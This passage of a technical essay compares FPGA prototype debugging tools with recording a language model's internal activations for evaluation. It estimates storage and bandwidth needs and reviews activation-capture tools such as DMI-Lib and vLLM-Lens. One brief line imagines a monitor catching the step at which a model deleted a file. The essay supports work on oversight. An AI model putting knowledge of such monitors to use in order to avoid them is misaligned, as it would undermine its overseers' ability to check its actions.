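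The engineer can set a breakpoint on a signal's value, a number of cycles or an assertion. Assertions normally work only in simulators, because FPGA software cannot compile them, so Wei and colleagues wrote a compiler that turns them into small circuits. They picked eight assertions at random from the code of Ariane, an open-source processor, and seven worked. The eighth checked for the unknown value X, which an FPGA cannot represent. The seven circuits needed 40 registers in total, while the processor has about 5,000. Assertions therefore let the engineer stop the prototype at the right moment with little extra hardware, without knowing which signals will matter afterwards.

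Zoomie can also write new values into registers and memories. If a known bug appears late in a long run, the engineer can correct the wrong values by hand and let the design continue, instead of fixing the bug, recompiling and starting again. Rerunning a trillion cycles at 50 MHz would take about five and a half hours.

When the engineer does have to recompile, Zoomie rebuilds only the part that they named at the start and reuses the rest. On a design with 5,400 small processor cores, which filled 95% of the FPGA's logic, this was about 18 times faster than the first compile. The vendor's own incremental mode saved very little time. Zoomie needs some spare space around the part, 30% by default, though 15% was enough in this test. The engineer still has to choose a region of the chip in advance, but this is much easier than guessing which individual signals to choose.

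With Zoomie, Wei and colleagues found the accelerator bug again in less than 20 minutes, compared with "more than 2 hours" the first time. The second figure understates the original search, which took four compiles before the fix, at about two hours each, and so must have lasted most of a working day. But the team already knew where the bug was when it repeated the search, which probably made it faster. Zoomie does save time, because an engineer who can see every register does not need to recompile to look at the next block. It is harder to tell how much time it would save on an unknown bug.

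The team also used Zoomie on hardware for a 100-gigabit network, running at 250 MHz, where a large set of ordinary hardware probes would have forced a lower speed. Zoomie cannot stop the network interface's clock, and packets keep arriving while the design is frozen, a limit that pause buffers cannot remove. A queue in front of the design drops packets when it is full, so the run after a pause may differ from one without a pause. Exact stepping is also difficult in a design with several unrelated clocks, because they do not tick together.

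Zoomie's readback is fast enough for an engineer to look around a stopped design, but much too slow to record consecutive cycles. At 0.39 seconds per read, a 50 MHz design would advance about 2.5 cycles per second, 20 million times slower than normal. Capturing 100,000 cycles would take nearly 11 hours, compared with one hour on Synopsys's prototype. An ordinary simulator would be faster than either, since Verilator managed about 900 cycles per second even on a very large processor.

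### Combining a fast run with a close look

Since a simulator is faster over consecutive cycles, an engineer can copy the state off the FPGA once and simulate what follows. Attia and Betz (2020) developed a tool for this, *StateMover*. The design runs on the FPGA until shortly before the part the engineer wants to examine, and the tool then moves its state to a simulator, where the engineer can see and change everything. The tool can also move the state back to the FPGA, where the design continues at full speed. At 900 cycles per second, simulating 100,000 cycles would take under two minutes. However, the simulator needs a model of whatever the design is connected to, and the engineer has to know when to stop the FPGA. *TurboFuzz* (2025) criticizes StateMover for the second requirement and mentions later work that takes a snapshot automatically when the design's behavior differs from a reference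 model's.

In *FERIVer*, Qin, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a small processor design. Their FPGA shares a chip with ordinary processor cores, which run a software model of what each instruction should do. At intervals the system pauses the design, reads its registers and compares their values with the model's. If they differ, it saves the values for a simulator, which produces waveforms. An engineer can watch other registers by changing a list of addresses, without recompiling, but memories must be marked in the code before the first compile to be watched.

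FERIVer reached 5.3 million instructions per second, 20 to 35 times faster than Verilator on the same programs. At that speed it probably does not check every instruction. Readback delivers at most 140 MB per second, and the smallest read appears to be 808 bytes, including padding. That allows about 173,000 checks per second, or one for every 30 instructions. A mismatch would then mean that an error occurred in the last 30 instructions, a short enough span for a simulator to locate it.

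Recording the inputs is another way to recover detail later, but saving every input wire on every cycle takes a lot of storage. *Vidi* (Zuo, Ma and colleagues, 2023) saves only the contents of transfers at the design's interfaces and the order in which they start and finish. On ten applications running on Amazon's cloud FPGAs, recording slowed the design by 2% on average, and the median recording was 1,092 times smaller than a cycle-by-cycle one. The replay is less exact, because a transfer may happen a few cycles earlier or later than it did originally, and Vidi does not guarantee that the internal state will match. This usually doesn't matter for reproducing a wrong output, but it could matter a great deal to an engineer who wants a register's value in one particular cycle.

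*Allowing Software Developers to Debug HLS Hardware* (Goeders and Wilton, 2015) describes a debugger for circuits that a compiler has generated from a C program. It has two modes, which trade visibility against speed. In live mode, the engineer steps through the program and can inspect any variable in the circuit's memory whenever it stops, but the circuit runs below full speed. In replay mode, the circuit runs at full speed up to a breakpoint while trace buffers record the program's path and its changing variables. The engineer then steps forwards and backwards through the recording, and the circuit runs again only if the engineer needs to see further back than the recording goes. The buffers can store about 4,300 lines of executed C code in 100 kilobits because they record the program's variables and not every signal in the circuit.

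Goeders and Wilton also insist on debugging the optimized circuit, which is the one the team will use. Programmers often turn off optimization to make software easier to debug, but in hardware this changes the timing, which may make a fault between two blocks disappear.

Teams that own both machines can find a bug on the prototype and then trace it on the emulator. Siemens' *Hardware-assisted verification through the years with Veloce* recommends this and presents the switch as quick. Parris, promoting a prototype that makes the switch unnecessary, writes that reproducing a failure on a slower machine can take days or weeks and often does not succeed. The engineer must keep cutting the test in half until it is short enough to run on the slower machine but still fails. Siemens and Parris are both promoting products, but they also describe different conditions. Siemens assumes that software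 models replace all the equipment around the design, so that both machines can receive the same inputs. Parris writes about faults that depend on unpredictable interactions between hardware and software, which are the most likely to escape earlier tests.

### How far the old contrast still holds

Emulators and prototypes increasingly use the same components. Synopsys builds both HAPS-200 and its ZeBu-200 emulator around AMD's VP1902 FPGA. AMD (2023) advertises eight times faster debugging on this chip and the ability to save and restore a design's state. Electronic Design's *Massive Chiplet-Based FPGA Designed to Make More Chips* adds that the chip supports continuous readback and can stream the data over PCI Express, a standard high-speed connection. Synopsys now offers tools for injecting faults into a design on simulators, emulators and prototypes.

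A prototype running at full speed still shows only the signals chosen before the run. An engineer can now stop the clocks, read every register and compute the other signals, but Synopsys's prototype then captures only about 28 cycles per second. Cadence's Palladium does the same about 36,000 times faster, within the limits of its trace memory.

Which machine gives an answer sooner depends mostly on how late in the run the fault occurs. Capturing 100,000 cycles takes an hour on the prototype and a tenth of a second on the emulator, so the prototype is faster overall only if it reaches the capture window at least an hour sooner. It can't do that for the hang in core 3, which occurs about 2.5 million cycles in, because the emulator would get there in under three seconds. The two machines take equally long when the fault is around 4 billion cycles in, roughly an hour of emulation. But Qassid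 and Jolley report that test workloads now run to hundreds of billions of cycles. An emulator at 1 MHz would need three and a half days to reach a fault 300 billion cycles in. A prototype at 100 MHz would reach it and finish the capture in under two hours, and even a prototype of a large design, running at 10 MHz, would take a little over nine.

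## How much internal state a running language model has

Engineers debugging a prototype choose in advance which signals to record because the FPGAs cannot export all of them at full speed. Evaluators face a similar limit only if a language model produces more data than the connected links and disks can handle. Whether they face this limit depends partly on how much of the data they need to save, since an emulator saves a small share of its signals and computes the rest.

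### What a run needs and what follows from it

A program can continue a run from step 40,000 if it has the weights, the tokens so far, the state of the random number generator and the sampler's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The generator follows a fixed rule, so restoring its state reproduces the same numbers. An evaluator who only wants to inspect earlier steps doesn't need the sampler's settings or the generator's state, because the saved text shows which token the sampler chose at each step.

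The weights and the tokens determine all the activations, including the KV cache, which the model carries from step to step. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that a layer computes each key and value by rescaling a token's residual stream and multiplying it by a fixed matrix (a key also gets a rotation that depends on the token's position), so a program that has the residual stream can recompute both. They generated 30 tokens with and without a cache on six small models, always taking the most likely token, and got the same text both times. The argument also holds for larger models, but an exact match requires doing the arithmetic in the same order, which a busy serving engine may not do.

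The same paper proposes saving one residual vector per token instead of the cache. On Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, this would take 5 KB per token, compared with 136 KB for the cache. This overstates the saving, because the residual stream changes at every layer and the keys at layer 20 are computed from the residual stream at layer 20. To get them from a vector saved at layer 1, the program has to run the layers in between, including their attention to earlier tokens. Saving the vector at all 34 layers would take 174 KB, more than the cache. A program that runs all the layers anyway doesn't need a saved vector, because it can look up the starting one from the token's number.

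### Where the comparison with registers is loose

The weights never change during a run, so they are more like a chip's circuit than the contents of its registers. An evaluator therefore needs only one copy of them for all runs.

The tokens resemble the inputs that an emulator records. The KV cache serves the same purpose as the emulator's snapshot, because it lets the model continue without reprocessing the sequence from the first token.

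Unlike a snapshot of hardware registers, one copy of a standard KV cache saved at the end of a run can replace a series of checkpoints, as long as the engine has not discarded or compressed any entries. The cache only grows, so dropping the last 10,000 entries from the cache at step 40,000 gives the cache at step 30,000. A register loses its old value at every tick, so an engineer needs a separate checkpoint for each point in the run they want to return to.

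Some newer models lose this advantage because many of their layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it with each token. This block behaves much more like a set of registers. In Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, 69 of the 93 layers work this way, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). The paper assumes the block's size, but SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, lists the same dimensions in the model's configuration: 96 heads per layer, each with a 128 × 128 grid. At two bytes per number, the 69 layers hold 217 MB for each request.

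The other 24 layers keep an ordinary but highly compressed cache that grows with each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports its size as 22.9 GiB per million tokens, or about 25 KB per token. To go back to step 30,000, a program can shorten this cache, but it can't undo the 10,000 updates made to the fixed block since then, so it needs a checkpoint from before that step or has to process the text again.

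*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) lists three smaller models with the same kind of mixture as Kimi K3. Their fixed blocks are about 44 to 155 MB.

### Counting the bytes

The size of a recording follows from a short formula:

bytes = tokens × layers × width × values recorded per layer × bytes per value

The width is the length of the residual stream vector. The formula expresses the number of values recorded per layer as a multiple of the width, so recording only the residual stream at each layer gives a multiple of 1.

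Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, is a good example because its dimensions are public and its design is conventional. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 64 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. Each group of eight attention heads shares one set of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if every head had its own. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the same number of layers and the same width, along with a vector length of 128 for each head. Most values take 16 bits, or two bytes.

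The residual stream takes 80 × 8,192 × 1 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token, or 1.3 MB. The keys and values together have 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per layer, a quarter of the residual stream's width, so the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the same figure for the cache.

A fuller recording would include the main intermediate vectors that each layer computes. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the places in a layer where its software can attach a hook. The table below is close to that list but leaves out the rescaled copies of the residual stream, which are easy to compute from the original.

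| Recorded in each layer | Numbers per token |
| --- | --- |
| Residual stream, before attention and before the MLP | 2 × 8,192 |
| Queries | 8,192 |
| Keys and values | 2 × 1,024 |
| Weighted sums of values from the 64 heads | 8,192 |
| Attention's addition to the residual stream | 8,192 |
| Three vectors inside the MLP | 3 × 28,672 |
| The MLP's addition to the residual stream | 8,192 |
| Total | 137,216 |

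The MLP takes up most of this because it has three inner vectors, each three and a half times as long as the residual stream. There are three because Llama's MLP starts with two matrices instead of one and multiplies their results together. The total is 16.75 times the width, which comes to 22 MB per token. The scores for the whole vocabulary after the last layer would add another 0.26 MB.

Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They need a separate calculation because they grow with the context. Each head in each layer has one weight for every token so far, so a new token adds 80 layers × 64 heads × 2 bytes = 10,240 bytes per token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, a single new token adds about 1 GB.

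An evaluation of 10 million tokens, which could be 100 runs of 100,000 tokens each, would produce the following amounts.

| What to save | Per token | 10 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 4 bytes | 40 MB |
| KV cache | 0.33 MB | 3.3 TB |
| Residual stream at every layer | 1.3 MB | 13 TB |
| All main vectors | 22 MB | 220 TB |
| Attention patterns | 10 KB per token of context | about 5,100 TB for 100 runs of 100,000 tokens |

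The last figure depends heavily on run length. If the evaluator divided the same 10 million into 1,000 runs of 10,000 tokens, the attention patterns would take about 510 TB, because the average token would have a tenth as much context.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates 1.97 GB for one type of activation over 1,500 tokens on this model. This matches the residual-stream row, since 1,500 times 1.31 MB is also 1.97 GB. The paper uses the same formula, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not the size of a recording on disk. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an actual recording, in which the company Goodfire saved one layer of a larger model for 3 billion tokens. It took up about 33 TB after compression, while the formula gives 43 TB before compression.

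In this model, the KV cache is 1.5% of the main vectors and the token is less than a millionth. The comparable figure for a chip's state elements is up to 10%. An evaluator who saves only the text of a 40,000-step run stores 160 KB, while the KV cache for the same run takes 13 GB. A snapshot of the registers in Intel's design takes 4.5 MB.

An evaluator could also save only the residual stream at every layer. A program could then recover any other vector in layer 50, for example, by running only that layer. It would compute the layer's keys and values from the saved residual streams of the earlier tokens, then repeat the layer's attention and MLP. So 13 TB would give access to nearly everything in the 220 TB, and to the attention patterns as well, without running the whole model again.

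### A trillion parameters

Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters (weights), is 14 times the size of Llama 70B but has less state. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2 Base* lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so the model's residual stream takes 61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes per token, or 0.87 MB.

Kimi K2's KV cache is smaller still, because its multi-head latent attention stores one short compressed vector per layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same kind of attention. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so its cache would also take 70 KB per token if each layer's vector held 576 numbers, the length Singh gives for DeepSeek-V3's predecessor.

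| Model | Parameters | Layers × width | Residual stream per token | KV cache per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 0.26 MB | 131 KB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 80 × 8,192 | 1.3 MB | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 × 16,384 | 4.1 MB | 516 KB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 61 × 7,168 | 0.87 MB | 70 KB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 × 7,168 | 1.3 MB | 25 KB, plus 217 MB per request |

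State grows more slowly than parameter count, partly because doubling a model's width doubles the number of results each matrix produces but quadruples the number of weights. A matrix that turns one vector of 8,192 numbers into another has 67 million weights and produces only 8,192 results to save. From the smallest Llama to the largest, the parameters increase 50-fold and the residual stream 16-fold. The KV cache increases only fourfold, because all three models have eight key-value heads and their caches differ only in the number of layers.

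Experts account for the rest of the difference. Each MLP layer in Kimi K2 has one expert that always runs and 384 that the router chooses from. Each expert has about 44 million weights, and together they hold nearly all of the model's trillion parameters. The router picks eight of the 384 for each token, so the other 376 don't run and produce no state to record. If the model had ten times as many experts and the router still picked eight, the state per token would barely change.

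The main vectors in Kimi K2 take up about 13 MB per token, if its attention heads are the same size as those SemiAnalysis lists for Kimi K3. This counts the three inner vectors of all nine active experts but only the sum of their outputs. Saving each expert's output separately would bring the total to about 21 MB, slightly less than for Llama 70B. For 10 million tokens, the residual stream would take up 8.7 TB and the main vectors about 130 TB. The attention patterns take up 7.8 KB per token of context, compared with 10 KB for Llama.

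Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Llama 70B but almost the same amount of residual stream. Saving its fixed blocks after every token, however, would take 217 MB each time, ten times as much as all of Llama's main vectors. An evaluator could use less storage by saving the much smaller vectors that update the blocks, along with an occasional checkpoint, and repeating the updates when needed.

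### How fast the data comes out

Whether an evaluator can record all this as the model runs depends on the slowest link between the GPU and the disk. A GPU's own memory is very fast, at 8 TB/s for Nvidia's B200 according to Singh. For the newer Rubin GPU, the hardware site Wccftech reports 22 TB/s, and Nvidia's figures for a data center with 40,000 of them work out at about 20 TB/s each.

Data usually leaves the GPU through PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's components, which is more than a hundred times slower. Singh gives 64 GB/s for a full-width fifth-generation link. Rubin has the same generation of link, according to ServeTheHome, another hardware site. Nvidia also sells pairs of Rubin GPUs connected to their processor by the much faster NVLink-C2C, which Wccftech lists at 1.8 TB/s per pair. Nvidia usually counts both directions in such figures, so the table below uses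 half.

Disks are slower still. The Micron 9650, a data-center SSD, reads at up to 28 GB/s and writes at up to 14 GB/s, according to HotHardware's *Micron Launches 9650 PCIe 6.0 SSD At A Blistering 28GB/s*. Micron's Toledo writes in *Micron 9650 SSD, the world's first PCIe® Gen6 SSD* that it was the first PCIe 6.0 drive to go into mass production.

The last two columns show how many tokens per second of Llama 70B's internal values each path could carry.

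| Path | Bandwidth | Residual stream | All main vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin GPU memory | 22 TB/s | 17 million | 1 million |
| B200 GPU memory | 8 TB/s | 6 million | 360,000 |
| NVLink-C2C, two Rubin GPUs, outward | 0.9 TB/s | 690,000 | 41,000 |
| PCIe, fifth generation | 64 GB/s | 49,000 | 2,900 |
| Writing to one SSD | 14 GB/s | 11,000 | 640 |

During decode, the model often produces data more slowly than these links can carry it. Singh calculates that a B200 running Llama 70B for one user with 128,000 tokens of context needs at least 22.7 milliseconds per token, because it has to read 140 GB of weights and 42 GB of cache each time. At the resulting 44 tokens per second, the main vectors would amount to about 1 GB/s, which a single drive can write easily. If 32 users with 4,000 tokens each shared the GPU, the cache size and step time would be the same, but each step would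 produce 32 tokens. The main vectors would then amount to 31 GB/s, about half of what PCIe can carry and enough to keep three drives busy. The residual stream would need less than 2 GB/s. Real engines run slower than Singh's ideal speeds, so the actual data rates would be lower.

Prefill is harder to record because the model processes many tokens at once. Singh estimates that a B200 would take 25 seconds to process a prompt of 128,000 tokens, or about 5,100 tokens per second. At that rate, recording the main vectors would require 112 GB/s, nearly twice the capacity of the PCIe link, while the residual stream would require only 6.7 GB/s. Short prompts run faster because attention takes less computation. By the same method, the model could process them at about 11,000 tokens per second, and the main vectors would then need almost four times the link's capacity.

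Larger models run on several GPUs, each with its own link, so more total bandwidth is available. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2, at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs while recording one layer. At that speed, recording the residual stream from every layer would produce 12 GB/s, which one drive could write. Recording the main vectors would produce about 180 GB/s, or 23 GB/s per GPU if the work divides evenly. PCIe could carry this, but the evaluator would need 13 drives writing at top speed.

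Newer hardware could make the PCIe problem worse. Decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is almost three times higher on Rubin than on the B200, while the PCIe link is no faster. Serving the 32 users in the earlier example would then produce about 85 GB/s of main vectors, more than PCIe can carry, so an evaluator would have to use NVLink-C2C or record less.

Attention patterns produce a disproportionate amount of data. For the single user with 128,000 tokens of context, copying them would take 58 GB/s, nearly filling the PCIe link at only 44 tokens per second. During prefill of the same prompt, they would average 3.4 TB/s. Yu and colleagues note that the fast attention code in serving engines never writes these patterns to memory, so a hook has nothing to copy. The evaluator loses little by leaving them out, because a program can compute the pattern for any chosen step from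 that step's queries and the cached keys.

All of these rates except the last are low by the standards of chip design. An emulated design of 100 million gates produces 12.5 TB per second, over a hundred times as much as Llama's main vectors during the long prefill. The evaluator's task is easier because an activation summarizes the work of many gates.

An engine could also keep recent values in the GPU's own memory and copy them out only when something looks wrong, as a prototype does with its trace buffer. A 10 GB buffer would hold the residual stream for the last 7,600 tokens or the main vectors for the last 455, which is about ten seconds of output for one user at 44 tokens per second. If 32 users shared the GPU, the buffer would hold the main vectors for only the last 14 tokens of each, so a monitor would have to react to the deleted file almost immediately to save the values from the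 step that caused it.

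## Reading internal values inside a fast serving engine

A monitor can only save recent values if they are still in the GPU's memory. Serving engines keep as few of them as possible, because writing values to memory and reading them back takes time. An evaluator has to change how the engine runs to read activations, and a badly designed change can slow the engine much more than moving the data does.

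### Why a fast engine hides its values

A GPU runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each apply an operation to many numbers in parallel. A simple version of attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, writes the whole matrix of weights to memory, and reads it back to combine the values. FlashAttention and similar fused kernels get the same result in one pass, keeping only running totals. Suppose three earlier tokens have scores whose exponentials are 1, 2 and 5, and values of 10, 20 and 40 (single numbers here, vectors in a real model). The kernel adds 1 × 10, 2 × 20 and 5 × 40 to get 250, adds 1, 2 and 5 to get 8, and divides once at the end to get 31.25. It never computes the attention weights themselves, which are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8.

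Engines also fuse many other operations. A compiler finds consecutive steps, such as adding a result to the residual stream and then rescaling it, and merges them into one kernel. The value between the two steps exists briefly in the GPU's registers and may never reach its main memory. A hook at that point forces the compiler to split the kernel and write the value out.

CUDA graphs cause a different problem. During decode, many kernels finish so quickly that the CPU can fall behind in launching the next ones. Engines for Nvidia GPUs therefore run a decode step once while recording every kernel launch, then replay the recording with a single command at each later step. Python code does not run during a replay. An ordinary hook in PyTorch, the library in which programmers write most models, is a Python function, so the replay skips it. The easy fix is eager mode, in which Python launches every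 operation separately, but the engine then loses the speed the graphs provided.

Tensor parallelism splits every large matrix in a model across several GPUs. Partway through a layer, each GPU has only a piece of a vector or a partial sum. The GPUs add their partial sums after attention and again after the MLP, which gives each one a full copy of the residual stream. A hook placed before this exchange copies fragments that somebody has to reassemble, while one placed after it copies the same vector from every GPU unless the programmer restricts it to one.

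Continuous batching mixes different users' tokens in the same array. If the engine is processing 500 prompt tokens for one request and generating one token for each of two others, it sends a single array of 502 rows through the model. The array doesn't mark where each request begins. Chunked prefill makes a request's rows even harder to find, because it splits a long prompt into pieces that go through the model in separate passes, alongside different requests each time. To find the row for step 40,000 of one evaluation, the recording software needs the engine's list of which rows belong to which request.

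### How DMI-Lib copies values out

Yu and colleagues designed their open-source tool, DMI-Lib, to record activations without giving up these optimizations. It works with vLLM and with Hugging Face's Transformers, a simpler and slower library that many researchers use.

The programmer adds a hook by writing two lines in the model's code. The hook inserts a copy operation into the model's own sequence of GPU operations instead of calling a Python function. When the GPU reaches this operation, it copies the vector to another part of its memory and continues. A CUDA graph can record and replay the copy like any other kernel.

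The copies go into a ring buffer, a fixed-size block of memory that the software fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. After each copy, the GPU writes a 64-byte note of the data's position and length to a second, much smaller ring that the CPU can check with little overhead. The note doesn't include the request or layer the data came from. The hooks that will run in the next step, and their order, are known in advance, so the CPU prepares a list of labels and matches them with the data later, without making the GPU wait.

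Meanwhile, a thread on the CPU checks for new notes. Once enough have accumulated, it copies a batch of data across the PCIe link while the model keeps running. Other threads move the data into ordinary memory, split the arrays into separate requests, and send them to a database. When a model runs on several GPUs, each GPU has its own ring buffer and threads, and labels its fragments so that the evaluator can join them later.

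Unlike a prototype's trace buffer, DMI-Lib's ring buffer keeps old data until the CPU has copied it out, so it can fill up when data arrives too quickly. During the long prefill of Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the main vectors would arrive at 112 GB/s while a fifth-generation PCIe link removed 64 GB/s. A 2 GB ring would fill in about 40 milliseconds and a 10 GB ring in a fifth of a second. A larger ring can absorb longer bursts, but it will still fill if the overload lasts.

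Evaluators can avoid overload by turning off hooks before the run, which removes their copying operations from the graph. If the remaining hooks still produce too much data, DMI-Lib by default keeps everything and makes the model wait. Under the alternative policy, the model keeps running and the software stops recording some requests. It can stop recording the newest requests first, so that those closest to finishing have complete records, or start with requests that don't match a pattern set by the evaluator. An evaluator who shares an engine with ordinary users could use such a pattern to favor the test requests. The list of requests to keep can change at every step without a new graph, because the copying operation reads it from memory each time.

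### What recording costs

Yu and colleagues ran their main offline tests on Hugging Face with one H100 GPU and three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 requests from two collections of real conversations. With seven hooks in every layer, or 224 to 280 in total, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead. Ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60%. nnsight, a research library for reading and editing any internal value with Python code, added 54% to 71% and ran out of memory on the largest model with 64 requests in a batch.

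With only one hook per layer, plus two at the end of the model, DMI-Lib added 1.0% to 3.3% overhead and nnsight added 21% to 57%. The best alternative to DMI-Lib, a rewritten version of Hugging Face's generation loop, still added 20% to 42.5%. Going from one hook per layer to seven barely changed DMI-Lib's overhead, so the amount of data was not what made the other tools slow.

In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, the team timed one prefill of 64 prompts with 128 tokens each, followed by ten decode steps. For decoding, they report only the last step. An overhead of 100% means the step took twice as long.

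| Method | Prefill overhead | Decode overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| DMI-Lib without its ring buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

Hugging Face's option hardly disturbs the model's calculations, but it makes the GPU wait while the data crosses to the CPU. This slows prefill most, because prefill produces values for 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 64 in a decode step. DMI-Lib without its ring buffer disturbs the calculations instead. Its hooks fall back on Python, so the engine can't replay its CUDA graph, which slows decode most. PyTorch hooks both disturb the calculations and make the GPU wait.

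The ring buffer also takes up memory that the engine could use for other requests. With a 2 GB buffer, the largest batch of Qwen3-14B requests that fitted on the GPU fell from 124 to 116, and from 183 to 180 in eager mode.

Yu and colleagues kept DMI-Lib's database in memory for the main tests, so these overheads don't include writing to disk. They tested disk writing separately on Qwen3-4B, recording one vector per layer and the final scores. The run took 384 seconds with no database, 389 with the database in memory, and 403 with it on disk. An evaluator who wants to keep the recording should therefore expect a further slowdown of several percent, and possibly more with seven hooks per layer.

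The conversations in the main tests were also weighted toward decode. In one collection, the average prompt had 211 tokens and the average answer 549. A programming agent that reads long files spends much more of its time in prefill, where values arrive faster. In a prefill-only test, even a small set of hooks slowed the model by 13% to 32%.

For online serving, the team sent requests to vLLM at random intervals and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Up to 16 requests a second, DMI-Lib increased the time per output token by less than 10%. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The debugging feature in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's engine, was much slower. It took 9.3 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-4B with one request a second, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for plain vLLM.

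### What happens when everything is on

Yu and colleagues then turned on all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, in the prefill-only test. Capturing attention patterns required a slower form of attention that writes out the attention matrix. The overhead rose to between 575% and 726%, depending on the size of the ring buffer, which wasn't much better than the 807% for PyTorch hooks. Recording only some of the requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

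At 692% overhead, the run takes 7.92 times as long as normal. If the PCIe link was busy the whole time, the hooks were producing about eight times as much data as it could carry in the normal run time. At 56%, the run takes 1.56 times as long, so the link could have carried only about a fifth as much data (1.56 / 7.92). The team probably had to give up the records of about four in five requests to regain the speed.

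The attention patterns probably caused most of this. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, written by DMI-Lib's developers, describes a different prefill test that recorded the residual stream, queries, keys, values, MLP vectors and final scores, but no attention patterns. The overhead was 14% with one request at a time and only 2.7% with 32. The two tests may have used different models and hardware, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the calculation of how quickly attention patterns grow.

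For an evaluation, waiting may be better than dropping data. A company can't serve its customers eight times more slowly, but an evaluator might accept that for a few important runs. Slowdowns in chip design can be far larger, and Synopsys's prototype runs more than three million times slower when it captures every register.

Evaluators can also reduce the overhead by turning off hooks they don't need. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of active hooks, DMI-Lib's overhead ranged from 0.4% to 16.9%, compared with 28% to 300% for PyTorch hooks.

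### Hooks that change the output

A recording tool should leave the model's behavior unchanged, but splitting a fused kernel can alter the result slightly. Inside a fused kernel, the GPU may keep intermediate values as 32-bit numbers even when the model stores its activations in 16 bits. A hook that splits the kernel writes the value to memory in 16 bits, so the next kernel reads a rounded version. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, rounds 1.003 to 1.

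Yu and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM by comparing the output with and without each hook, bit for bit. When the whole model used 32-bit numbers, none of the hooks they could place changed the output, including those on the residual stream. The results with bfloat16 included the following.

| Hooked value | Effect on the output in bfloat16 |
| --- | --- |
| Token numbers | none |
| Queries and keys | output changes |
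| Values, weighted sums of values, attention's output | none |
| Attention scores and patterns | no access with fused attention |
| MLP input, inner vector and output | none |
| Final rescaled vector and vocabulary scores | none |

Queries and keys may be the exception because the model rotates them according to the token's position before using them, which gives the compiler more steps to merge.

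If hooks change rounding even slightly, the model can pick a different token when two are nearly equally likely, and the text then continues differently. Adding a hardware probe to a prototype carries a similar risk, but the model evaluator has an advantage, because the recorded activations still belong to the transcript that the hooked model produced. The difference matters mainly when the evaluator wants to know exactly what the model would have done without hooks. Evaluators can easily test a given set of hooks by running the same prompts with and without them.

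### Tools that work inside vLLM

DMI-Lib is a research system, but evaluators also have simpler options, such as vLLM-Lens from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It plugs into both vLLM and Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. An evaluator names the layers to record in the request. The plug-in reads vLLM's internal list of requests to find the right rows, compresses the activations without losing information, and returns them with the model's answer. Because every GPU in a tensor-parallel group has the same residual stream after the exchange, the plug-in copies from only one of them.

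The developers timed vLLM-Lens on 1,000 completions from OPT-30B, an older open model, while recording one layer of the residual stream for every token. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, but 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. TransformerLens is a popular research library that rebuilds each model in its own code so that researchers can hook almost anything. The developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster, which may have helped it, but most of the gain seems to come from using a fast engine.

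vLLM-Lens is fast but records only the residual stream, so anyone who wants another value has to edit its source code. The developers expect coding agents to make such edits fairly easily.

vLLM also has its own extraction feature. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the developers built it for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models need the large model's residual stream as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass it on. The feature adds a dummy draft model that does no calculation and simply stores what it receives in its own KV cache. vLLM then manages these vectors as it would any other cache, which takes care of batching and chunked prefill, and a separate component writes them to disk.

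vLLM has a feature for saving a model's hidden states, and its documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, lists offline analysis of a model's internals as one use. The feature saves values only for the prompt, not for the tokens the model generates, and its first version made the engine wait during each write to disk. Schmitt-Ulms gives an example in which four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB for a sequence of 8,000 tokens. In ProjectDMX's prefill test, which excluded storage overhead, the feature slowed vLLM by 20% with one request at a time and by 42% with 32, although it recorded much less than DMI-Lib. ProjectDMX was testing a rival to its own tool, but the feature was built for preparing training data, which has less need for speed.

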